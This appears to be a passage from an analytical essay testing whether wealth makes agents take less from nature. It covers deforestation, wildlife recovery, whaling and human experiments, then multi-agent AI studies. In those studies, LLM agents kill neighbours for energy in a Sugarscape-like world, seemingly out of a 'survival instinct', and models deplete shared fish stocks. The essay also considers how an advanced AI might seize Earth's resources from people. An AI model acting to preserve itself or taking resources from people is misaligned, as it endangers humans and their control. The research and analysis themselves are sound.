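Mills and Waite think a partial recovery is possible because the doomed species don't all disappear as soon as people clear a forest. In their example, about 2.5% of the remaining doomed species die out each year, so half are gone after roughly 28 years and 90% after 92. If the forest grows back in time, the rest can survive.

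Restoring forest saves more species the sooner a country becomes rich enough to do it. Suppose a country clears half its forest, which under Dietz and Adger's rule eventually eliminates 16% of its species. If it restores all the forest 40 years later, about 10% of the original species have already died out, but the other 6% that would have been lost can still survive. If it waits 92 years, it can save less than 2%.

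Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the whole forest returns at once. Mills and Waite point out that new forest may take decades to become suitable for species that can live nowhere else, and those species would keep dying out while the trees grew.

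## Imports, laws and changed tastes behind the gains in rich countries

Forest has regrown on old farmland in parts of the rich world, and wolves have returned to Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands. These recoveries would support the abundance argument if they happened because rich people no longer found it worthwhile to take from nature. But perhaps rich countries now import what they used to take from their own land, or governments banned the taking, or people came to like wild animals more.

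### How growth changes harm

In their 1991 work on the free-trade agreement, Grossman and Krueger distinguished three ways that growth changes the harm an economy does. The economy produces more, which does more damage (the scale effect). It produces a different mix of goods, such as fewer crops and more software (the composition effect). It also adopts cleaner methods, so each unit of goods does less damage (the technique effect).

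A hypothetical country produces 100 units of goods a year, half of them crops, and needs one hectare for each unit of crops. Its output then triples. The table adds one effect at a time.

| | Crops grown at home | Hectares per unit | Hectares farmed at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before growth | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Three times the output | 150 | 1 | 150 |
| Crops fall to a fifth of output | 60 | 1 | 60 |
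| Each hectare yields twice as much | 60 | 0.5 | 30 |

The country is three times as rich and farms 40% less land. But crops could have fallen to a fifth of its output for either of two reasons. People may have had enough to eat and spent their extra income on haircuts and concerts, which is close to what premise 2 predicts. Or they may consume 150 units of crops and import 90 of them. In that case, if foreign farmers need one hectare per unit, the land used at home and abroad to supply the country has risen from 50 hectares to 120.

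Importing the crops moves the harm elsewhere, which is called *displacement*. Studies such as Dietz and Adger's count only the harm inside each country's borders, so displacement looks like improvement in their data.

### What rich countries clear abroad

Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove of Princeton University measured displacement in *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025). They estimated how much of the range of each of more than 7,500 species of forest birds, mammals and reptiles was lost to supply each of 24 developed countries. To do this, they combined satellite maps of forest loss between 2001 and 2015, trade data linking farm and forest products to the countries that consume them, and maps of where the species live.

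The 24 countries caused 13.3% of these species' worldwide range loss through deforestation abroad. On average, they did about 15 times as much harm abroad as at home. Mongabay reports that 95% of 404 critically endangered species lost habitat, and that consumption in the 24 countries accounted for a sixth of that loss. For about a quarter of critically endangered species, international consumption caused more than half of the habitat loss, according to Down To Earth's *Rich countries driving biodiversity loss in other nations through agricultural, forestry imports*.

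The ratio of 15 is high partly because the harm at home was so small. Many rich countries had cleared much of their forest long before 2001, so they had less left to destroy. If the ratio holds for the 24 countries as a group, their harm at home and abroad adds up to about 14% of the world total. The other 86% had other causes, including consumption in the countries where the forests stood.

Most of the 24 countries did their greatest harm in nearby regions. The United States did the most harm in Central America, and China and Japan did the most in Southeast Asia. Madagascar was an exception because several distant countries seemed to do much harm there. Wiebe suggested that vanilla exports might be one reason. Dominic Martin and colleagues disputed this in *Nature* in April 2026. They argue that Madagascar's forest loss comes largely from families who clear small plots to grow rice for themselves,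 according to Wyss Academy's *Getting the diagnosis right* (2026). Vanilla grows only in the north-east of the island, often under trees. Wiebe and Wilcove published a reply (2026) the same day.

If Martin and colleagues are right, the 13.3% is somewhat too high, and people who are short of food are doing much of the damage in one of the world's richest places for wildlife. This fits the abundance argument better than most of the evidence does. But *Unveiling pervasive assumptions*, an opinion paper by Carmenta, Bastos Lima and colleagues, argues that conservationists wrongly blame poor people for losses that wealth and consumption mostly cause. (Julie Zähringer is an author of both the paper and the critique.) Both can be right if rice farmers do most of the clearing in Madagascar and richer consumers cause more of it elsewhere.

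Other studies find that rich regions do much of their harm abroad. *Oil crop supply chains drive rising global biodiversity loss* estimates that in 2020, 79% of the biodiversity damage from the European Union's consumption of oil crops, such as soybeans, occurred outside its borders. The figure was 86% for North America. But it was 77% for China, which is much poorer per person, so a country doesn't have to be very rich to displace harm.

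Estimates of trade's share of global biodiversity loss vary widely, but they cover different places, products and kinds of loss, so they can't be compared directly. *Global Human Consumption Threatens Key Biodiversity Areas* attributes about a third of potential vertebrate losses in important sites to trade. TUM's *New Paper from Livia Cabernard et al. reveals Biodiversity Impacts* reports that farm and food exports from regions such as Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia account for almost 80% of the biodiversity loss from changes in land use between 1995 and 2022.

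All of them also assign blame by tracing products to the people who consume them. This method doesn't show what would have happened if those people had bought something else. A Brazilian soybean farmer who lost European customers might leave the forest standing, or might sell to China.

A rich country that returns its own farmland to nature may leave the world's wildlife worse off, because production can move to countries with more species. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimate that if Britain returned a large area of cropland to nature, production would move to countries such as Australia and Ukraine, and could do five times as much harm there as it prevented in Britain. Returning the same area of Brazilian soybean farms to nature could do about five times more good than harm, because Brazil has so many species to protect.

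### Two waves of extinction

Wiebe and Wilcove, with Corina Tarnita, then asked how trade changes extinctions over time. In *Trajectories of biodiversity loss and extinction from trade globalization* (2025) they adapted a model of how diseases spread. In their version, people convert natural land to farmland and may later abandon it, much as healthy people catch a disease and later recover. Through trade, demand in one region can lead people to convert land in another.

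Clase's *Trading Extinction?* compares the model with bird records and reports that about 131 bird species have died out because of habitat loss since 1500. In developed countries, the rate of these extinctions peaked around 1900 and has fallen since, while in developing countries it has risen. The worldwide rate has been falling slowly.

That decline is good news and what a defender of the Kuznets curve would hope to find. But 131 extinctions in five centuries is about one every four years, so the trend in each group of countries depends on few species. The rate could also have fallen because the most vulnerable birds were already gone. Butler Nature's *What new extinction data reveal about the state of life on Earth* (2025) adds that populations are still shrinking even where extinctions have slowed.

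The model predicts a second wave of extinctions if export farming keeps expanding in the tropics, because a few years of clearing can destroy the entire range of a species that lives in a small area. In one part of north-eastern Brazil, the spread of cropland has eliminated four bird species in the last 25 years. Wilcove warns of a sharp rise in extinctions, though future shifts in land use are hard to project, according to the paper.

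### Why forests came back

Many countries have gone from losing forest to gaining it, a change geographers call the *forest transition*. *Forest resources of nations in relation to human well-being* gives two explanations: farmers leave poor land, often in the mountains, for jobs in towns, or wood becomes scarce and governments and landowners plant trees. Worldwide, net forest loss fell from 7.3 million hectares a year in the 1990s to 3.3 million in 2010–2015, though most tropical countries were still losing forest.

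The first explanation is perhaps the best human example of premise 3. Suppose a hillside produces $5,000 worth of food a year and needs one full-time worker. It is worth farming if the worker could earn $3,000 elsewhere, but not if the worker could earn $30,000. Higher wages therefore make the hillside too expensive to farm, and the forest can return even if nobody cares about trees.

But this only works while farming depends on human labour. If a machine lets one worker farm ten such hillsides, the labour cost for each falls back to $3,000, and the land is worth farming again as long as the machine costs less than $2,000 a year per hillside.

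Imports also contribute, because people can more easily stop farming a hillside when food comes from somewhere else. *Ten facts about land systems for sustainability* warns that forest gains in richer regions can be linked to clearing elsewhere, often in the tropics. It is hard to say how much of the regrowth depends on imports. Rich countries would have abandoned some steep, stony land anyway, and without imports they might have farmed their best land more intensively rather than go back to that poor land.

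### Wolves, bison and beavers

Some large animals have recovered strongly in Europe. Hunters and farmers had eliminated the European bison from the wild by the early twentieth century, leaving only tens in captivity. By the end of 2021 there were almost 10,000. Our World in Data's *Wild mammals are making a comeback in Europe thanks to conservation efforts* (2022) also reports that beavers, once down to perhaps a few thousand, now number more than 1.2 million. The data cover 24 mammal species, about a tenth of those in Europe, and the others may be doing less well.

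Conservationists brought back the bison by starting a pedigree book in the 1930s, breeding the surviving animals and releasing them from 1952, so imports can't explain its recovery. People also reintroduced beavers in more than 25 countries. Sweden's brown bears recovered mainly because the government introduced hunting quotas in 1981, and Sweden pays compensation where wolverines breed. Europe's farmland was shrinking over the same period, which gave many of these animals more room. Louise McRae, who worked on the report behind these figures, told the World Economic Forum (2022) that the vast majority of the recoveries were due to human efforts.

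Whether people let wolves live seems to matter more for their recovery than how rich the people are or how much land they have abandoned. Wolves have spread through land that people still use heavily. *Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues, 2025) reports at least 21,500 wolves in 2022, 58% more than a decade earlier. Germany went from one pack in 2000 to 184 in 2022. Norway is sparsely populated but has fewer than 100 wolves, because it kills them to keep their numbers down, as Sweden and Finland also do. Romania and Bulgaria are much poorer than Norway and have more than 1,000 each.

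People also harm wolves out of fear, as the householder does wasps, and fear doesn't disappear as people grow richer. In the European Union, wolves kill about 56,000 of 279 million domestic animals a year. Compensation comes to about €17 million, or less than four cents per inhabitant. Although sparing wolves costs so little, Di Bernardi and colleagues describe intense disputes over them, including in Sweden, where the deaths of around ten hunting dogs a year cause serious conflict.

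Wealth may have helped some animals more directly. Lindsey, Chapron and colleagues (2017), in *Relative efforts of countries to conserve world's megafauna*, attribute part of Europe's recovery to social changes that reduced the hunting of deer and similar animals for food. People who can buy plenty of other food don't need venison, which is a kind of satiation. But they mostly replaced wild meat with farmed meat, so some of the harm shifted from deer to pigs and chickens.

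### Which countries make the most effort

If wealth made people more generous to animals, rich countries should do the most for them. Lindsey and colleagues scored 152 countries on three measures: the share of the country where large wild animals live, the share of that area the country strictly protects, and the share of its income it spends on conservation at home and abroad. They multiplied the three measures and took the logarithm.

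Botswana ranked first in an index of large-mammal conservation, followed by Namibia, Tanzania, Bhutan and Zimbabwe, according to The Conversation's *Poorer countries do more for the conservation of large mammals*. The United States ranked 19th. Countries with above-average scores had a mean income of about $15,600 per person, compared with $24,100 for countries below the average. About 70% of African countries scored above average, while 21% of European countries were rated major underperformers.

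However, the index measures luck as well as effort. A country scores well if its large animals survived prehistoric hunters, as Botswana's did and most of Europe's did not. The index also counts the animals a country has now, even if they are disappearing, as in many African reserves. Some of the effort is also self-interested. Botswana and Kenya earn money every year from tourists who come to see living elephants and lions, which gives them a stake in the animals' survival that resembles a ruler's encompassing interest in its subjects.

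The richest countries spent a disproportionately large share of their income on conservation, with Denmark, Italy and Canada at the top. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of concern, which grows with wealth. But European countries spent an average of only about 0.019% of their income on conservation, or less than $2 in every $10,000, and Norway's contribution probably includes money for keeping predators scarce.

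Rich countries also spend most of their conservation money at home. Lindsey and colleagues cite an estimate that countries spend about $14.5 billion a year on conservation within their own borders, 94% of it in developed countries. Industrialised countries give only about $1.1 billion a year in conservation aid, though they promised $2 billion in 1992. They therefore spend roughly twelve times as much on conservation at home as abroad, whereas the countries that Wiebe and Wilcove studied did about fifteen times as much harm abroad as at home.

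Conservation spending can do a lot of good. Butler Nature describes an analysis of 665 conservation efforts, two-thirds of which improved biodiversity or slowed its loss. Removing invasive species, restoring habitat and protecting land worked especially well.

### What stopped the whaling

Whaling is a good test of these explanations because people hunted whales for a few products, found substitutes for nearly all of them, and eventually banned the hunt. In the early nineteenth century, Americans hunted sperm whales mostly for lamp oil. According to a popular story, petroleum saved the whales because kerosene later replaced that oil.

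The whale catch was falling before kerosene lamps became common in the 1860s. In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, Messinger and Trembath, who think technology is the main thing that spares nature, credit earlier substitutes such as lard oil and coal gas. *Whale blubber and horse manure* puts more weight on scarcity. Whale oil output began to fall about a decade before the fleet peaked in size, which suggests that whalers were trying as hard as ever but finding fewer whales. Both explanations may be right, since people won't pay more for a scarcer product when they can buy a cheaper substitute.

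The reprieve didn't last. Engines and explosive harpoons let whalers catch fast species that had always escaped them, and factory ships let them process the bodies at sea. Chemists learned to turn whale oil into margarine. Whalers killed about 6,000 blue whales a year around the First World War and nearly 30,000 in 1930–31, according to Resilience's *Why Oil Didn’t Save the Whales* (2020). In 1950 they killed more than 8,000 sperm whales, over three times as many as in 1850. According to Scientific American, the industry killed about 2.9 million whales between 1900 and 1999, more than two-thirds of them in the Southern Hemisphere.

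The net-gain rule explains how a substitute could save whales and new technology could then put them back in danger. Suppose the oil from one whale sells for $100 and costs $80 to obtain. Kerosene pushes the price down to $60, and the whalers stop. A factory ship then cuts the cost to $30, and they start again, although the oil still sells for only $60. The countries that sent out factory ships were far richer than the America of the 1840s, and their wealth helped pay for the ships.

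According to the Daily Maverick (2025), the largest whales once made up 80% of the total weight of all marine mammals, which is why whaling could reduce that total by roughly 70%.

Governments set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to limit whaling, but its early rules did little, and the catch rose steeply. According to *Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014), the Soviet Union killed 534,204 whales in the twentieth century and hid a third of them from the commission. In 1982 the commission agreed to a moratorium on commercial whaling, which began in 1986.

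Messinger and Trembath argue that the moratorium was possible only because substitutes came first. At a meeting of lubricant makers in 1971, a speaker reported additives that matched sperm oil in performance and price, and the United States passed its law protecting marine mammals the following year. The economists Schneider and Pearce also think economics did more than the moratorium to save whales (*Did regulation save the whales?*, 2005). In the Resilience article, Chris Smaje replies that substitutes for almost every whale product existed long before 1982 and whalers kept hunting anyway. Smaje partly credits the decline in the catch, fear of extinction, and campaigners who put small boats between whales and harpoons.

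The order of events supports one of Messinger and Trembath's claims, that the rules failed while whaling was very profitable and succeeded once giving it up was cheap. But scarcity and substitutes alone would probably not have kept the ships in port, because whales become cheaper to catch as they recover and some people still want the meat. Japan, Norway and Iceland, all rich countries, were among those that objected to the moratorium or held out against it. Substitutes seem to have made the ban affordable, and the ban, backed by public feeling, gave whales time to recover. Wealth helped pay for research on substitutes, but no country stopped whaling simply because it was rich.

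Some of the harm may have moved elsewhere. Messinger and Trembath point out that consumption of palm oil, a key ingredient in margarine and cosmetics, grew rapidly in the decades after the moratorium. People now clear tropical forest for palm oil and other crops.

The total weight of the world's marine mammals began to rise again after 1986, according to Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025), but some whales will take a very long time to recover. *The Impact of Whaling on the Ocean Carbon Cycle* reports that hunting reduced the Southern Ocean's blue whale population by more than 99%. A population at 1% of its original size needs about 79 years to recover if it grows by 6% a year, and about 156 years if it grows by 3%.

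## Experiments that vary need in people and artificial agents

Experiments come closer than history to isolating the effect of wealth, because researchers can sometimes change how much someone needs while keeping most other things the same.

### Letters in the wrong mailboxes

*Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) describes an experiment on 180 rich and 180 poor households in one city, with average wealth of about €2.5 million and €27,000 respectively. In the autumn of 2013, researchers wearing a Dutch mail company's uniform delivered one letter meant for someone else to each household. The household could see a postcard through the envelope, in which a grandfather told his grandson Joost that he was sending him €5 or €20. Half the envelopes held a banknote, and the other half held a bank-transfer card that only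 Joost could use.

| Contents | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer card | 86% | 48% | 38 points |
| Cash | 77% | 28% | 49 points |

Temptation seems to explain only a small part of the gap between rich and poor households. Rich households returned far more of the cards, even though nobody could profit by keeping one. The gap was 11 points wider for cash, but that difference could be due to chance.

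Rich and poor households also differ in education, age and much else, so the time since payday is a better test of need. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while the return rate of rich households didn't change.

An earlier version of the study, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2017), *Are the rich more selfish than the poor*, reports results for cards and cash separately. Its fitted model implies that poor households returned about 66% of cards in the week of payday but only 17% three weeks later. For cash, the return rate stayed near 28% all month. Financial pressure therefore seems to have made poor people less likely to do a stranger a favour, without making them more likely to keep his money. Perhaps many of them needed the cash so much, even just after payday, that further pressure made no difference.

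The earlier version concludes that rich and poor households are equally altruistic after allowing for financial pressure and the poor's greater need for cash. But the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. On the model's scale, estimated altruism is 0.78 for the rich and 0.85 for the poor, and the standard error of the difference is 0.38. The text of the 2021 article omits the model and reports that a 31-point gap in returned cards remains after allowing for payday and the distance to a mailbox, and that the data can't identify the cause.

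Another part of the experiment suggests that premise 2 is true of these households. The researchers offered people €20 for themselves if they posted an enclosed envelope, and 69% of rich households and 60% of poor ones did so. Rich households were thus less willing to run the errand for their own €20 than for Joost's card, while poor households were more willing. Still, most of the millionaires went to the mailbox. (Some may have wanted to help with the research, which the letter described as a study of the postal service.)

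A completely indifferent household would never have returned a card, because posting it takes about three minutes and earns nothing. The experiment therefore tests how need affects people who already care a little about strangers. If the financial-pressure explanation is right, having enough money lets people act on that concern.

Even among people who care about others, money may not be the main influence on whether they help. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* describes a lost-letter experiment in city suburbs. People in higher-status suburbs were more helpful, but the difference was associated with their education and occupations, and economic resources had no consistent effect.

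### Whether high status makes people behave worse

Some psychologists have argued that wealth makes people more willing to take from others. *Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies in which people of higher class behaved less ethically. The researchers argue that people with more resources depend less on others, so they pay less attention to them and view greed more favorably. If so, wealth removes a restraint on taking as well as the need to take.

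In one of these studies, drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut off a pedestrian at a crosswalk. In another, the researchers asked some participants to compare themselves with people at the bottom of society and others with people at the top. They then offered everyone sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Participants who had compared themselves with the bottom took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60. This experiment randomly varied how high in rank participants felt, but it didn't change how much they had.

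Most attempts to repeat these studies have failed:

- The original crosswalk study covered only 152 cars. *The relationship between social class and unethical and prosocial (traffic) behavior* (2023) covered 374 drivers in a small Austrian city and found no link between the status of the car and failing to stop.
- Jung, Smeets and colleagues (2023), in *Social status and unethical behavior*, repeated both of the original driving studies and found no such effect either.
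- Balakrishnan, Palma and colleagues (2017), in *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed*, repeated a study that asked people how likely they would be to do things like steal cash or take bribes at work. Class made no difference in three attempts, and in the fourth, people of higher class gave more ethical answers.
- Batruch, Sommet and Autin (2025), in *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries*, repeated a study in which participants imagine hiring someone for a job that will soon disappear. In the United States, France and India, people of higher class were slightly less willing to deceive the applicant. In Switzerland there was no clear difference.

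The Austrian paper also lists three studies that found worse behaviour among people of higher class, so the question isn't entirely settled. But the original claim now looks doubtful, at least as a general rule. This doesn't establish that people of higher class behave better, because the differences in Batruch and colleagues' study are very small and class includes much more than need.

### Apples and beams

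With artificial agents, researchers can change the supply of a resource and nothing else. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) did this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* with a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid and pick apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a set delay. The agents can also fire a beam at each other, and two hits remove the target from the game for a while. A hit earns no points, so the only reason to fire is to have all the apples to oneself.

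The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps. They fired often if apples grew back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired less if apples grew back quickly or the rival soon returned. Agents that gave more weight to future points were generally more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. But when apples were extremely plentiful, even these agents didn't learn to attack.

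This result fits the abundance argument's conclusion, even though premise 2 was false of these agents, because each apple was worth as much to them as the one before. They stopped attacking because apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, so removing the rival would have gained them nothing.

The following table uses a simplified version of the game, in which two agents share the apples equally and neither can pick more than 10 a minute.

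| Apples growing back each minute | Picked with a rival present | Picked alone | Gain from removing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

When the supply is 20 apples a minute, an attack is a waste of time. But if each agent could pick 100 apples a minute, removing its rival would gain it 10 apples a minute at that supply, and 50 at a supply of 100. Attacks wouldn't become pointless until the supply reached 200. Leibo and colleagues' agents could never get faster at picking apples, whereas an AI that could build more machines could keep increasing how much it could collect.

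In the apple-picking game, agents with larger neural networks attacked more. Leibo and colleagues think this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves score more by catching their prey together. Larger networks cooperated more in that game, because hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone. The results therefore don't show that more capable agents are naturally more aggressive. The networks were also tiny by modern standards, with two layers of 32 units each by default.

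Researchers still use Gathering. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the players' strategies, but apples always grow back after 25 steps, so the paper doesn't test the effect of plenty.

### Language models without food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Moving used two units of energy, staying still used one, and agents died when their energy ran out. They could share energy with their neighbours, or kill them and take their energy. The instructions explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

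To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They then repeated the trials with one sentence added to the instructions: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Trials with an attack | With the "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% |

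Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of the original trials, although it was as close to death as the agents that killed. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as scarcity.

The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that the researchers ran only six trials of each kind. If so, a model that never attacked could still have a true attack rate as high as 46%. Even a drop as large as GPT-4o's, from five attacks to one, would happen by chance about one time in twelve.

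The study did not include a matching two-agent trial with plenty of food. In longer simulations with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared a lot and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked. Those simulations differed from the two-agent trials in many other ways, so we can't compare them to determine how much of the violence was due to hunger. They do suggest that available food doesn't prevent every attack.

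Masumori and Ikegami see signs of a survival instinct that the models picked up from human writing, but another of their experiments casts doubt on this. They told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which killed its neighbour in half of the starvation trials, headed into the poison every time. GPT-4.1 mini, which never killed anyone, obeyed only a third of the time. A consistent survival instinct should have made Gemini avoid the poison.

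The models may instead have been acting out a familiar kind of story. Many novels and films feature two starving strangers with nothing to eat, and one agent wrote to its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." GPT-4o's response to the "game" sentence fits this explanation, since the sentence changed the story without changing how much energy anyone had. The researchers saw similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder words, but they still told agents in the rules that an agent without energy would die.

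A model that kills because killing seems to fit a story is still dangerous. But its behaviour when resources are plentiful would depend on which stories about the rich and powerful it follows, and some of these are about conquerors as well as philanthropists.

### Running out of fish

Agents can also ruin a resource that starts out plentiful. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource. According to *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), each run has five agents that all use the same model, and each agent's goal is to consume as much as possible, though it also needs the resource to last.

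Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the fishers leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. Five fishers can take 10 tonnes each every month without depleting the lake. If they take 15 tonnes each, the remaining 25 tonnes grow to only 50. If they try to take 75 tonnes again the next month, they will catch all 50 and leave no fish to reproduce.

Only the most powerful models ever kept the resource from running out, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Most models never succeeded. The models' ability to talk to one another was important to success.

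The agents may have failed because they didn't foresee the consequences of what they took. To test this, researchers told them how much each agent could take without shrinking the shared supply. If lack of foresight is the cause, the agents are more like the builder who destroys the ants' nest than the beekeeper who takes honey, and starting with more fish wouldn't prevent the damage. In a lake ten times the size, the fishers could sustainably take 100 tonnes each, but if they took 150, the fish would run out as soon as in the smaller lake.

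Later work has mostly changed the rules the agents live under. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) studies self-government in a GovSim world and cites other recent work on elected leaders, punishments and reputation. Such studies could help people design groups of AIs that share resources well, but they don't test whether an agent with more than enough leaves others alone.

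### Unequal power and growing demand

The agents in these simulations were evenly matched. Both players in Gathering had a beam, and both starving agents could kill. An agent may therefore leave its rival alone only because the rival could fight back, so we can't tell from these results whether abundance would protect a rival that couldn't.

Researchers could test this by giving only one player in the game Gathering a beam and then varying the supply of apples. If there are more apples than the armed agent can pick, it should leave even a defenceless rival alone, because an attack would waste time and gain nothing. A more revealing test would let the armed agent spend apples on extra pickers. It might then keep finding uses for more apples, which could make removing the rival worthwhile again.

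Masumori and Ikegami came close to testing demand that grows in this way. Their agents could reproduce by spending 150 units of energy. In one experiment with GPT-4o mini agents and plenty of food, the population grew exponentially for 200 steps, but the researchers had turned off attacks. When they turned attacks back on, they also capped the population at 60. Under that cap, GPT-4.1 mini agents with plenty of energy settled near their food, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

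Abundance might not last if nothing limits the number of agents. Suppose 100 agents double in number every 50 steps, in a world that can feed 6,400. They reach that number after 300 steps. Ten times as much food would delay the shortage by only about 166 steps, and the population would then be ten times as large.

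## How far the human record applies to advanced AI

Humans are only one example of a species that became far more powerful than its neighbours. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other examples and finds no general rule that the cleverer species takes over. For instance, chimpanzees don't control the leopards they live among, and leopards quite often kill them.

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, points out that people have symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology, while chimpanzees have neither. He argues that an AI might have better science and machines than people do, but couldn't gain the same kind of advantage over them, because people already have language and technology. This is a good reason to doubt that AIs would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to chimpanzees. It is a weaker reason to feel safe, because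 better technology alone can endanger a weaker group. Early sailors had language and technology but couldn't catch fast whales, and later crews almost exterminated those whales using better engines and harpoons.

People's attitude to animals is only one possible model for an AI's attitude to people. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists parents and children, aliens, and biologically enhanced humans as other partial comparisons. But we can learn little about an indifferent agent from the first two, because parents usually love their children and humans have never encountered aliens.

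The record of how humans have treated animals can predict what an AI would do only as far as the causes are the same. Whalers wanted oil, and demand for the margarine made from it could grow only with the number of people and their appetites. Whaling declined because whales grew scarce, chemists found substitutes and campaigners won a ban. For the comparison to hold, an AI would have to want something that people hold or depend on, have a limit to its demand, and face some similar restraint. The first condition is the most likely to be met, since it requires only that Earth's energy and materials be useful. The other two are much more doubtful.

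### Why people left some of nature alone

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Nature is Doomed*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that people have left nature alone only where they couldn't work out how to use it. He allows one exception, which is that wages have risen so much over the last few centuries that some old uses no longer pay. His grandparents, for example, farmed poor land in Kentucky during the Depression, and that land is now forest. People still know how to farm it, and Hanson thinks they still would if immigration were unrestricted.

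The "only" is too strong, since governments stopped whaling while whales were still worth catching. But much of the evidence fits. *Biodiversity change under human depopulation in Japan* (Uchida, Matanle and colleagues, 2025) reports that about two-thirds of Japan is forest, largely because the mountains are too steep and remote for most other uses. Around 40% of that forest is plantation. The forests that grew back when farmers left for jobs in towns also fit, although *Forest transitions* (Rudel, Coomes and colleagues, 2005) argues that such recoveries did little for biodiversity.

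The economist Anton Korinek explains in the lecture *The Economics of Transformative AI* why labour became so expensive. Before the Industrial Revolution, land was scarce and workers were easy to replace. Afterwards, machines and knowledge grew faster than the population, so workers became scarce, and living standards in advanced countries rose about 20-fold. If building more server farms or robots can add workers, labour will no longer be scarce, and competition will push the wage for any job a machine can do down to the cost of the machine.

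Cheap robots would make the abandoned hillside from the earlier example worth farming again, however rich its owner was. A shortage of workers had protected the hillside, and in human history that shortage happened to grow along with wealth. An AI economy could be far richer than today's and have no shortage of workers.

Hanson expects the protection to end eventually even without AI, because economic growth can't continue at its present pace. An economy growing by 2% a year would be about 10⁸⁶ times as large after ten thousand years, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Once growth falls below the rate at which the population can grow, wages fall and poor land is worth farming again. Hanson concludes that within ten thousand years, and more likely within a few centuries, people will be using nearly everything, leaving little besides farms, pets and small parks.

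A world government could prevent this by protecting nature, blocking innovation or limiting the population. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, because governments mostly redirect competition into a struggle to control the government. The argument therefore depends on competition, which a single AI in charge of everything wouldn't face. That AI could leave Earth alone without a rival overtaking it, but it would still need a reason to do so.

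### Smaller families and cheap copies

Falling fertility also limits human demand, though Hanson doesn't expect this limit to last. Women had 2.3 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 around 1990, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think births have now fallen below the level that keeps the population steady. They expect the world's population to peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN does, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026).

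Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. They suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. This explanation doesn't depend on a society deciding that it has enough.

Fewer people also don't always mean more wildlife. Uchida and colleagues studied birds, butterflies, fireflies, frogs and plants at 158 Japanese sites over periods of 5 to 17 years. Where the human population was falling, every group declined except non-native plants. Built-up land didn't shrink at any of the 64 sites that were losing people, and it expanded at 17. But the sites were mixtures of rice fields, ponds and woods, where many species depend on traditional farming. The study also didn't include mammals, and bears, for example, might do better than fireflies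 when a village is abandoned.

Japan's total food footprint also stayed about the same from 2008 to 2022, with some 90% of the land and water it required lying abroad, according to *Changes in Japan's food consumption footprints under human depopulation* (Barrahmoune and Matanle, 2026). But the population fell by only two or three per cent in those years, so we wouldn't expect much change yet.

None of the reasons people have fewer children would stop an AI from copying itself. An expert human takes twenty or thirty years to raise and train, while an AI could copy itself in minutes if it had the hardware. Hardware is therefore the limit, and Korinek suggests estimating growth from how long robots and server farms would take to double their own number.

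Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models people and machines as two populations that obey the same kind of rule:

L′ = G(x) × L

A population's growth depends on the quantity of goods each member uses, and its size is steady when each member gets just enough to live and raise a replacement. Suppose land and energy are in fixed supply, a person needs 10 units of energy a day to live and raise a replacement, and a machine that does the same work needs 2. Investors will keep adding machines as long as one more machine earns at least the 2 units it needs. Competition then drives the pay for that work down to about 2 units, which is too little for the person to live on.

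Thomas Malthus described a similar trap for humans two centuries ago, in which any gain in income leads to more people to feed. An Econlib review of Hanson's book about copied human minds calls this model "a colossal failure" for biological people, but says it would apply to minds that can be copied like software.

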